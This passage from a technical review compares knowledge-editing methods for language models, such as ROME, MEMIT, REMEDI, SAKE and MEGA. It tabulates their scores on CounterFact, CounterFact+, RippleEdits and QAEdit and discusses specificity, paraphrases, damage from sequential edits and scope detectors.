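Chanin and colleagues held out half of each relation's facts for testing and used one layer and one rank for all the relations in a model, which leaves much less room for tuning. Their success rates were still 78 percent or higher, which shows that the directions work on new facts. But because they edited every layer, used the weaker success criterion, and left out one-to-one relations such as capitals, their results don't show how much of the original 81 percent came from tuning.

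The evidence on newer models is more about the maps than about the edits. On Olmo 3, Rohweder and colleagues found a faithfulness of 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers, almost the same as for GPT-J. They acknowledge that they chose their settings on the same subjects they scored, and they did not edit any answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations (2026)* covers 15 relations, mostly in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It describes its findings as correlational and says that a test that intervenes on hidden states is still needed. Xia and Kalita also did not check whether faithful maps give successful edits.

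### The same edits by CounterFact's standards

The causality score corresponds to CounterFact's efficacy score, but it is stricter and covers a narrower set of facts. It covers only facts the model already knows, and each new object is one the model already gives as the answer for another subject.

The experiment did not test whether an edit still works when the prompt is paraphrased. Hernandez and colleagues tried several prompt templates for four relations, and the causality scores hardly changed between templates, at 92 to 94 percent for capitals, 90 for sports, 55 to 58 for occupations and 96 to 97 for superlatives. The scores for capitals and occupations are lower than the 99 and 66 percent in their main results, and they do not explain the difference. But they used a separate map for each template. A paraphrase test would compute $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ from "The capital of France is" and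 add the same vector in "What is the capital of France? It is the city of".

The experiments also did not test whether edits affect neighboring subjects. If a user edits activations only on the prompt about Miles Davis, the model's answer that Carol Jantsch plays the tuba cannot change. An informative test would therefore have to include the decision about when to apply the edit. Shared benchmarks that compare activation edits with weight edits first have to specify how that decision is made.

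The evidence for fluency is four sample continuations. For instance, after an edit from Apple to Google, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with "Google" and went on to mention Google Maps. All four are readable, and this one fits the new fact, but Hernandez and colleagues present them as a qualitative check and did not compute the entropy of the generated text.

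## How ROME and MEMIT score on CounterFact and on harder tests

Researchers have tested weight edits much more thoroughly than edits along relation maps. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit one fact at a time and scored it on every CounterFact measure, with 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. For MEMIT, they inserted 10,000 facts into one model in a single batch.

### The original results

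| Model and editor | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 1 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 621.8 | 29.8 |
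| Fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 387.8 | 24.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 1 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 622.8 | 35.5 |
| ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 620.1 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 10,000 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 10,000 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

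Fine-tuning here means gradient descent on a single layer, and the constrained version limits how far any weight may move. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-J learned every new object but got nearly 90 percent of the neighborhood prompts wrong. The constrained version did well on the neighborhood prompts, but its edits carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighborhood prompts, though it lowered the neighborhood score by three to four points.

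The entropy score does not detect some losses of fluency. Meng and colleagues edited 50 facts with both ROME and constrained fine-tuning, then asked 15 volunteers to compare the texts that the edited models generated. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent, even though the two methods have almost the same entropy score on GPT-2 XL.

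With 10,000 facts, MEMIT kept most of this performance. ROME, applied to the same facts in sequence, scored about 50 on all three preference tests, which is chance level because each test compares only two objects. Its consistency score of 3.3 confirms that the model no longer writes relevant text. Its overall score, a harmonic mean, is still 50.3, more than twice the unedited model's 22.4, so this measure can rank a ruined model above an intact one. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's decline on GPT-J began at 32 edits. For small batches, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific, which they attribute to ROME's exact constraint on the new value.

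### Weight editors of 2025 and 2026

Many weight editors newer than ROME and MEMIT aim mainly to stay effective over longer series of edits. AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to a null space, is a common point of comparison. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran it with the official code, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. GPT-J scored 99.8 on efficacy, 96 on paraphrases and 76 on neighborhood prompts, within half a point of the published figures. Llama 3 8B scored 99, 93 and 69 on the same measures. AlphaEdit therefore stays effective over many more edits than sequential ROME, but it reduces specificity on Llama 3 8B, whose neighborhood score was 89 before editing.

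The fluency and consistency scores did not replicate. Suresh and Hariharan measured a fluency of 522 for edited GPT-J, compared with 618 in the original paper, and do not explain the discrepancy. Their unedited GPT-J also scored lower, at 515 compared with the 622 that Meng and colleagues measured, so the cause is probably a difference in how the two groups generated or scored text rather than damage from the edits.

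*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) gives credit only when the correct object is the model's top prediction. An unedited Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scores only about 15 on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts under this rule, so the paper's scores can't be compared with those in the table above.

### Neighborhood prompts that mention the edited subject

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never mention the subject of the edit. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) suspected that this hides side effects. After they used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, the model should still answer "French" when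 given "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

| Neighborhood score | GPT-2 XL, original prompts | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, original prompts | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models favor recent words, and the added sentence contains the wrong answer. On GPT-J, the score falls by about 20 points without an edit, 46 with ROME and 42 with MEMIT, so more than half of the decline with either method comes from the edit.

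The researchers also measured how much each edit shifts the model's whole distribution over next words. By this measure, too, ROME and MEMIT did much worse on the new prompts than on the old ones. On GPT-2 XL, however, MEMIT shifted the distribution slightly less than constrained fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning had the better neighborhood score. The researchers don't recommend fine-tuning instead, because it handles paraphrases so poorly. They tested only single edits and no dialogues.

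The failure comes mostly from the name "Darrieux" earlier in the prompt, not from Montesquieu's own key. When the altered matrix processes that name, it adds a vector that favors "English", which later layers can use when they predict Montesquieu's language. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that this vector is too strong. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for the facts inserted with ROME. The paper also reports that later layers attend disproportionately to the edited signal.

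A temporary edit at "Darrieux" could cause the same error, because it also leaves a strong signal that later layers use. The user could avoid the error by not applying the edit when the question is about Montesquieu, but a weight edit acts whenever the name appears. By contrast, the failures in CounterFact's original neighborhood test happen because the weight edit is permanent, since those prompts don't contain the edited name.

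### Reversed and indirect questions

After a ROME edit, a model usually doesn't give the new answer unless the prompt names the subject. In informal trials with GPT-2, a model edited to make English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux still answered French when the prompt identified her only by one of her films. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt about Rome's famous sights still produced the Colosseum. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Temporary activation edits at the subject have the same limitation.

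Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, turned such questions into a benchmark. RippleEdits tests facts within two steps of the edit, using hand-written rules for what should change. The abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The examples below add Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince, and the scores are for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the subsets:

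| Test | Example question | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition with a fact about the object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 |

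The edits did much better with other names for the same subject, scoring at least 86.8 in every setting. Logical generalization scores varied widely. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 for random facts and 5.5 for popular subjects, which have many more related facts to keep consistent.

ROME's most damaging result is on relation specificity, which tests other attributes of the edited subject. The model answered all these questions correctly before editing, so an editor that did nothing would score 100. ROME's edits lost more than 60 percent of these facts. This is consistent with its search for the new value, which ignores them. The loss does not show up in CounterFact's neighborhood score, which covers only other subjects.

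An analysis of 200 wrong answers per model supports the same conclusion. In models edited with ROME, only 20 to 27 percent of the errors were the old answer. The rest were wrong objects, unrelated text, or non-answers such as "unknown". So most of the errors came from edits that disturbed the related fact without correcting it.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", without changing the weights. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. On relation specificity for popular subjects, it scored 78.0 to ROME's 20.6. The model still lost about a fifth of the unrelated facts, so the permanence of weight edits can't be the only reason for such losses. A temporary edit could also change the answer to a question about Prince's mother if it is active during that question. Questions about the founder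 of Paisley Park Records are hard for both kinds of edit, because the model would have to look up the new sibling after working out that the founder is Prince.

Later papers disagree about which questions are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes two-step questions as the worst case in RippleEdits, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category. The averages for ROME and MEMIT are consistent with *ChainEdit*'s description. Two-step questions were worst only for MEND, an editor that uses a trained network to predict weight changes. Holmov and colleagues suggest that these failures all occur because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it.

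### When the model has to write the whole answer

Many evaluations since CounterFact use teacher forcing and count how many tokens match, so they don't show what the model would write on its own. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tested edited models under the conditions of ordinary question answering. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and they edited each model only on questions it had got wrong.

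To find out which conditions inflate the scores, they varied them on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. They used R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME that computes its keys consistently. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above:

| Condition | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, matching tokens counted | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
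| The model's own earlier tokens as input | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The answer runs on until a normal stopping point | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Changing the stopping point lowered ROME's score by 23 points. Replacing teacher forcing with the model's own tokens lowered it by only 8, though Yang and colleagues emphasize teacher forcing most. The two changes are related, since teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. With no fixed length, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Editing may not have caused all of this rambling. Llama 3 8B is a base model without chat training, and the test includes no questions that it answered correctly before the edit, so the experiment has no measure of how often the unedited model rambles after a correct answer.

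The paper's headline accuracy of 38.5 percent on Llama 2 is an average over six editors, including one that scored 1.2 percent. ROME and MEMIT scored above that average, at 58.5 and 55.2 percent. On CounterFact, the realistic conditions lowered ROME's success on Llama 3 from 99.9 to 87.7 percent and MEMIT's from 99.8 to 88.2 percent.

The scores on CounterFact's paraphrases cast more doubt on the original results. On Llama 3, ROME scored 42 percent under teacher forcing and 49 percent under the realistic conditions. The ROME paper reported paraphrase scores of 96 and 99 percent. The models differ, but much of the gap is probably because these tests require the model to produce the new object, not just give it a higher probability than the old one.

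Yang and colleagues describe their study as proof that these problems exist, not as a survey of all editors. The scoring problems do not depend on whether an edit is permanent, so the causality scores for edits along relation maps, which are based only on the object's first token, could hide the same errors.

### Damage from one edit and from thousands

A single weight edit can make a model worse at predicting text unrelated to the edited fact. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, on Wikipedia articles. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and in extreme cases perplexity exceeded a million. The average for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose only from 9.46 to 9.59, and GPT-2 XL's average was 17.9 after a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits. On CounterFact, ROME had only slightly lowered GPT-2 XL's fluency score.

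In practice, corrections arrive over time. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time, ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions correctly under realistic scoring on all three models tested. With teacher forcing, they scored at most 11.4 percent on the edited questions and 5.2 percent on unrelated ones. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 facts in one batch, but still scored below 30 percent. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 facts, performance on the first batch was good initially but fell sharply as the later batches followed.

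This damage does happen because weight edits are permanent. Temporary edits can't accumulate in this way, although choosing the right one for each prompt is harder when there are a thousand of them.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that AlphaEdit, which should in theory prevent the accumulation, uses only an approximate null space. AlphaEdit treats small singular values, such as those below 0.02, as zero, so every edit slightly changes the outputs for preserved keys. Over 2,000 edits of Llama 3 8B, these changes added up, and the total was often larger than with MEMIT.

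Adding the keys of earlier edits to the keys that each update must preserve helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues prove that this also keeps the total change to the weights smaller, as long as successive edits don't cancel each other out. Just making each update smaller worked less well. When they doubled MEMIT's weight on the old keys, or protected the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead of those already edited, the weights changed less but efficacy fell.

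BetaEdit combines this protection with a penalty for the leakage, and Liu and colleagues report that it still works after 10,000 edits. On Qwen3, several earlier editors had efficacy scores between 44 and 88 after 300 edits and zero after 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Long series of edits also lowered the models' scores on reading comprehension and commonsense tests and weakened their refusals of unsafe requests. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists EvoEdit and LOKI as further attempts to extend the null-space approach to long series of edits.

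## Activation edits and weight edits compared on the same benchmark

No published study appears to have tested edits along a relation map on the whole CounterFact suite, so this section compares ROME and MEMIT with other activation edits. REMEDI is the closest substitute because it also adds an offset to the hidden state at the last subject token. Two later methods, SAKE and MEGA, instead change states at the end of the prompt and include a scope detector. The results for these three methods show what temporary edits can achieve, but an edit from an inverted relation map might score higher or lower than any of them.

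### REMEDI and ROME on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on 5,000 CounterFact records and tested it on another 5,000. They compared it with ROME, fine-tuning, and two baselines that change only the prompt. The prefix baseline puts the new fact in front of the prompt. The replacement baseline swaps the subject for one that already has the new object, for example replacing Versace with Harrods in a prompt about Versace's headquarters.

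| Method | Efficacy | Neighborhood | Fluency | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 598.8 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 620.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 381.3 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| Prefix | 80.2 | 100.0 | 591.4 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Replacement | 79.9 | 100.0 | 613.3 | 33.0 | 7.5 |

ROME beats REMEDI on every metric except the neighborhood score. Their efficacy scores are nearly equal, but ROME leads by more than nine points on consistency, so its new facts show up more often in generated text when the model isn't prompted for them directly.

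REMEDI's neighborhood score is 100 and ROME's is 79.1, but the gap would be only about 4 points if both were scored by CounterFact's own rule, which rewards correct answers rather than unchanged ones. REMEDI gets 100 because the researchers apply it only to the named subject, so the model's answers about the neighbors cannot change. Under CounterFact's rule, those same answers would score about 83, because unedited GPT-J already fails 17 percent of the neighborhood prompts. In the REMEDI paper, Hernandez and colleagues conclude that ROME changes facts about related subjects about 21 percent of the time, while REMEDI never does. But given GPT-J's failure rate before editing, the edit can't be responsible for most of ROME's failures.

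The prefix baseline scores 100 in the same way, because the new fact is removed from the prompt before the model is asked about a neighboring subject. CounterFact+ keeps a sentence stating the new fact in the prompt, which lowers even the unedited model's score.

Hernandez and colleagues intended the replacement baseline as a realistic upper bound on consistency and fluency, but ROME exceeds it on both. The baseline's efficacy is also surprisingly low. GPT-J gives the new object a higher probability than the original in only 79.9 percent of cases when the new object is true of the subject, compared with at least 98 percent after an edit. GPT-J may not have learned about some of the replacement subjects. The gap also fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that facts inserted by ROME get much higher probabilities than the model's original facts.

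On these models, REMEDI is more reliable than stating the fact in the prompt. Its efficacy was 97 on GPT-2 XL and 98 on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, while stating the fact in the prompt scored 84 on both. The advantage may be smaller on stronger models, because Hernandez and colleagues note that most of their prompts already worked in GPT-4 without intervention.

REMEDI's essence score is slightly below ROME's and far below the prefix's, so these scores don't show that a temporary edit preserves the subject better. After an edit that makes Leonhard Euler work on opera, GPT-J describes him as a composer born in Venice, which is at least a plausible consequence of the new fact. Other edits cause damage that doesn't follow from the new fact. An edit that gives Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin turns it into an anime series, and one that moves the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to CBS also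 changes the years it aired. Because REMEDI doesn't change the weights, this damage doesn't persist beyond the prompt.

About a third of the test records ask for an attribute whose exact text never occurs in REMEDI's training data. Efficacy on these records is 95.5, compared with 99.5 on the rest, so the editor has learned more than a list of attributes. The same breakdown casts doubt on the fluency comparison, because the two groups have fluency scores of 508.6 and 474.5, and no average of these can give the 598.8 in the table above. The researchers tuned the method with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, but computed the final scores with random sampling. The breakdown probably used greedy decoding. If so, the choice of decoding changes the fluency score by more than 100 points, about five times the gap between REMEDI and ROME.

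REMEDI can also correct errors that ROME isn't designed for. In the experiment on occupations, GPT-J reads one sentence from a biography and has to name the person's job. It gets 55 percent right, and 71 percent when REMEDI adds an offset computed from the same sentence. When the sentence is left out of the prompt, the offset raises accuracy from 5 to 66 percent. A lasting weight edit would make little sense here, because another person with the same name probably has a different job. Llama 2 13B, however, already gets 71 percent right from the sentence alone, and REMEDI adds only one point.

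### Edits with a scope detector

In the REMEDI experiments, the researchers choose where to apply each edit. Later methods leave that choice to a scope detector.

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, fit each edit to many sentences instead of one prompt. A language model such as GPT-4 writes 100 paraphrases of the editing prompt, all of which stop just before the object. The model to be edited then processes them, and the researchers record its final hidden state at the last token. These are the source states. To get the target states, they put an instruction in front of each paraphrase that tells the model to repeat the sentence with the new object and not to mention the old one. SAKE then computes an affine map from the source states to the target states:

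$$m(h) = Ah + b, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means of the source and target states, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are their covariance matrices. If both sets are normally distributed, this is the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other while moving the states as little as possible.

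In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose the source states have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target states have mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5. A constant offset of 8 moves a source state at 4 to 12, which is four standard deviations from the target mean. The transport map moves it to 11, which is two standard deviations away, so an unusual paraphrase still ends up among plausible target states.

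On CounterFact, Scialanga and colleagues used a constant offset and got the new object on 35 percent of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 41 percent in Llama 2 7B. A transport map raised these figures to 85 and 82 percent.

SAKE's map is affine, like a relation map, but it takes the object state for one fact to another object state, whereas a relation map takes any subject's state to an object state. SAKE applies its map just before the model outputs a word, so its success isn't evidence of how the subject's hidden state represents the fact.

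SAKE's scope detector applies the map if the Euclidean distance between the prompt's embedding and the center of the embeddings of the edit's own sentences is below a threshold, 6.75 for CounterFact. A higher threshold applies the map to more paraphrases but also to more neighboring prompts. Scialanga and colleagues show this trade-off on the first 150 CounterFact edits, which are also among the 2,000 edits in their main test. If they chose the threshold from those 150, the reported balance may be slightly too favorable.

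In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) present MEGA, which uses the same kind of map and detector but steers a range of middle and late layers. They chose these layers after analyzing how edited models produce their answers. MEGA reduces the states to 512 principal components before fitting the maps.

*REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one system on 10,000 CounterFact records. For each edit, it collects 512 pairs of sentences that differ in the name of the object, for example Apple and Google as the creator of the Apple A5 chip. Principal component analysis reduces these pairs to two vectors, which a trained matrix turns into a direction. REACT adds a multiple of this direction at every layer if a separately trained classifier accepts the hidden state.

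*TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses ROME's trigger to detect whether a stored fact applies to a prompt. It stores each fact as a text note, along with steering vectors and a removable ROME-style weight edit. For each token of a new prompt, the detector computes the fraction of the change that a ROME edit of the fact would pass on to that token's key, then takes the largest value. Each fact's threshold is halfway between the lowest value on its own prompts and the highest on prompts with the same relation but other subjects. A prompt that stays below the threshold gets neither the note nor the weight edit.

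### The scores, with what switches each edit on

The table covers results on CounterFact. "Key match" means that the altered matrix responds to any token in proportion to how well that token's key matches the subject's key.

| Study and model | Edit | What switches it on | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J | ROME | Key match | 100.0 | – | 79.1 |
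| Same | REMEDI | The researchers | 98.2 | – | 100.0 |
| Scialanga and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | ROME | Key match | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 |
| Same | MEMIT, all edits at once | Key match | 60.0 | 36.6 | 67.2 |
| Same | SAKE | Distance to known sentences | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| Scialanga and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | ROME | Key match | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 |
| Same | MEMIT, all edits at once | Key match | 74.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
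| Same | SAKE | Distance to known sentences | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | ROME | Key match | 100 | 80 | 86 |
| Same | MEMIT | Key match | 81 | 45 | 99 |
| Same | SAKE | Distance to known sentences | 99 | 85 | 83 |
| Same | MEGA | Distance to known sentences | 99 | 93 | 87 |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | ROME | Key match | 100 | 81 | 91 |
| Same | MEMIT | Key match | 100 | 83 | 94 |
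| Same | SAKE | Distance to known sentences | 98 | 83 | 84 |
| Same | MEGA | Distance to known sentences | 99 | 91 | 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | Key match | 99.8 | 52.3 | 94.7 |
| Same | REACT | Trained classifier | 95.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Zhao and Wu, Qwen3-8B | ROME-style edit alone | Key match | 95.3 | 79.7 | 94.8 |
| Same | Text note and steering | Nothing for the note; key match above a threshold for the steering | 99.3 | 96.7 | 81.7 |

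Only scores from the same study are comparable, because studies measure success differently. For example, Zhong and colleagues require the new object to be the top prediction, while Zhao and Wu check the model's written answer and count only neighbors that the model got right before the edit. Cao and colleagues base their results on 120 edits, so a single edit can change a score by almost one percentage point, and they report scores for their methods at the best settings.

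With an automatic detector, activation edits no longer get the perfect neighborhood score that REMEDI had. On Llama 2, both studies find that ROME scores 7 or 8 points higher than SAKE at protecting neighbors, and MEMIT also beats MEGA. A temporary edit that a detector switches on by mistake can harm a neighbor just as a weight edit can. On GPT-2 XL, ROME, SAKE and MEGA score within a few points of each other. MEMIT's 99 there is less impressive because its edits often fail even on the editing prompt.

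The activation edits do better on paraphrases. MEGA leads ROME by 13 points on GPT-2 XL and by 10 on Llama 2. Part of this lead probably comes from extra data, since SAKE and MEGA fit each edit to about 100 paraphrases, while ROME uses a single wording with random prefixes. In a test on 150 edits, SAKE's paraphrase score rose as sentences were added and reached 84 percent with 50 sentences.

SAKE's advantage over MEMIT depends heavily on how the test is run. Scialanga and colleagues inserted all the MEMIT edits at once but reset the model after every ROME edit. Cao and colleagues ran MEMIT one edit at a time. In their test on Llama 2, MEMIT and SAKE both scored 83 percent on paraphrases, and MEMIT scored 10 points higher on neighbors.

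REMEDI is also the only one of these activation edits with published fluency and consistency scores on CounterFact. The papers on SAKE, MEGA, REACT and TASK Memory score the models' answers but do not check longer text for repetition.

### Specificity depends on the trigger

Cao and colleagues tried several versions of MEGA that use the same detector but steer different components of the network. On Llama 2, steering only the MLP outputs never produced the new object on the editing prompt, yet specificity was 0.888, the same as for the complete method. Evidently the detector switched both versions on for the same neighbors, and either intervention was enough to change the answers there. On GPT-2 XL, steering only the MLP outputs left specificity at 0.99 because the intervention was too weak to change many answers. The versions that reliably produced the new object all had specificity close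 to 0.87.

Scialanga and colleagues likewise conclude that the detector mainly determines SAKE's specificity. They leave specificity out when they compare the transport map with a constant offset, because both versions use the same detector. They also put their detector in front of ActAdd, which adds the difference between the activations for two prompts. ActAdd produced the new object on only about a third of paraphrases, far fewer than SAKE, but its specificity was within about four points of SAKE's on both models.

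Two methods that put the new fact in the prompt as text show an even starker contrast. The prefix baseline in the REMEDI study scores 100 on neighbors because prompts about neighbors omit the new fact. IKE, which also adds 16 worked examples, keeps the new fact in the prompt even when the question is about someone else. Cao and colleagues measured its specificity at 17 percent on GPT-2 XL and 34 percent on Llama 2.

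In the cleanest test, Zhao and Wu gave Qwen3-8B a library of 300 CounterFact facts stored as text notes. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, retrieved two notes for each question. When given both, the model answered 83.3 percent of paraphrases with the new object and kept 64.9 percent of its correct answers about neighbors. They then showed the model a note only if the key-based detector accepted it. The paraphrase score fell only slightly, to 82.2 percent, while the neighborhood score rose to 96.9 percent. The notes and the model were the same in both runs, so the detector accounts for the whole difference.

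Adding one permanent weight edit for all 300 facts to the word-based search lowered the neighborhood score further, to 51.3. Loading each fact's weight edit only when the detector accepted it gave 94.7. The detector also removed irrelevant notes from the prompt, so temporary loading may not explain the whole gain. The result does show that a weight edit can be temporary. Zhao and Wu add the low-rank change to the matrix while the model answers one question and then remove it, so the edit uses ROME's offset but lasts only as long as an activation edit.

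Temporary loading also avoids conflicts between versions of a fact. These conflicts arise because two versions have almost the same key but need different values. In a test with 100 facts, 50 of which later changed, a single weight edit covering every version gave the current answer 1.3 percent of the time. When the system kept separate edits and retired the outdated ones, 99 percent of answers were current.

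Zhao and Wu conclude that the detector, not the steering vector, makes each edit specific to its fact. When they replaced each fact's steering vectors with the average over all 300 facts, the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the three scores in the table above, fell only from 0.919 to 0.909. Using another fact's vectors gave 0.875, still better than the 0.811 for the text note alone.

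This part of their argument doesn't apply to REMEDI or SAKE. The vectors in TASK Memory only make the model follow or ignore a text note, so they can be nearly the same for every fact. Without the note, they produced the new object in 1.7 percent of cases, no more than the unedited model. An offset that has to turn "trumpet" into "guitar" without any text must itself specify the guitar. Zhao and Wu also cite work by Jumle in which models made clean use of 96 to 98 percent of facts in the prompt, but at most 15 percent of facts stored as steering alone. REMEDI's score of 98.2 shows that activation edits can do much better, at least on CounterFact's easier test of preference.

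REACT's perfect neighborhood score suggests that a trained classifier can be a better switch than a distance threshold. But Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on the same benchmark, where the neighborhood prompts follow familiar patterns. Their results on EVOKE, a benchmark for unwanted side effects of edits, are more informative. One of its tests resembles CounterFact+: after an edit that makes Prague the twin city of Houston, the prompt contains the new fact followed by a question about Regensburg's twin city. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new object's average probability was 37 percent with MEMIT and 5 percent with REACT. It was 7 percent with GRACE, whose edits reach only 1 percent of paraphrases and so leave most prompts unaffected. REACT's edits thus add little or nothing to the error caused by including the new fact in the prompt.

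### Prompts that cast doubt on the edit

Scialanga and colleagues also tested whether an edit survives when the user disputes it. Their first type of prompt states the new fact, objects that it can't be right, and asks the model to think again. Their second type goes further and gives the old object as the correct answer. The scores are the percentages of 150 CounterFact edits for which the model still produced the new object:

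| Edit | GPT-2 XL, objection | GPT-2 XL, old object stated | Llama 2 7B, objection | Llama 2 7B, old object stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ROME | 33.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 23.3 |
| ActAdd | 82.0 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 98.0 |
| SAKE | 98.7 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 98.7 |

Cao and colleagues found much the same for ROME and SAKE, and MEGA scored at least 97 percent on both types.

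The position of the edits probably explains most of this. ROME changes the vector at the subject's name, and the later layers then combine it with everything else in the prompt, including the objection. SAKE changes the state from which the model predicts the next word, after the model has processed all the text, so little can override the edit if the detector responds.

The test has a weakness, because the doubting prompts already contain the new object. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, a version of MEGA that steered the attention outputs in the first half of GPT-2 XL produced the new object for only 16 percent of the plain editing prompts, but for all of the doubting prompts. That perfect score doesn't show that the edit was robust, since the edit usually failed on the plain prompts. The steering seems to have been just strong enough to make the model repeat a word that was already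 in the prompt.

The scores on doubting prompts also largely determine the overall ranking. Cao and colleagues average five measures, two of which use doubting prompts, and on Llama 2 this gives MEGA 0.95 and MEMIT 0.69. Averaging only the other three, accuracy, paraphrases and neighbors, gives MEGA 0.93 and MEMIT 0.92. On GPT-2 XL, MEGA still leads ROME by about four points on the three-measure average. Users may not always want an edit to resist objections, since the model will then keep the edited answer even when a user has found an error in it.

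### Related facts and other facts about the subject

Both studies also used the part of RippleEdits that covers popular subjects. The table gives Cao and colleagues' results in percent. In the Prince example, "onward" questions ask for the new sibling's profession, "indirect" questions refer to Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records, and "other facts" include his mother's name.

| Model and edit | Edited question | Onward | Indirect | Other names for the subject | Other facts | Average |
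|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55 | 24 | 0 | 22 | 38 | 28 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 45 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
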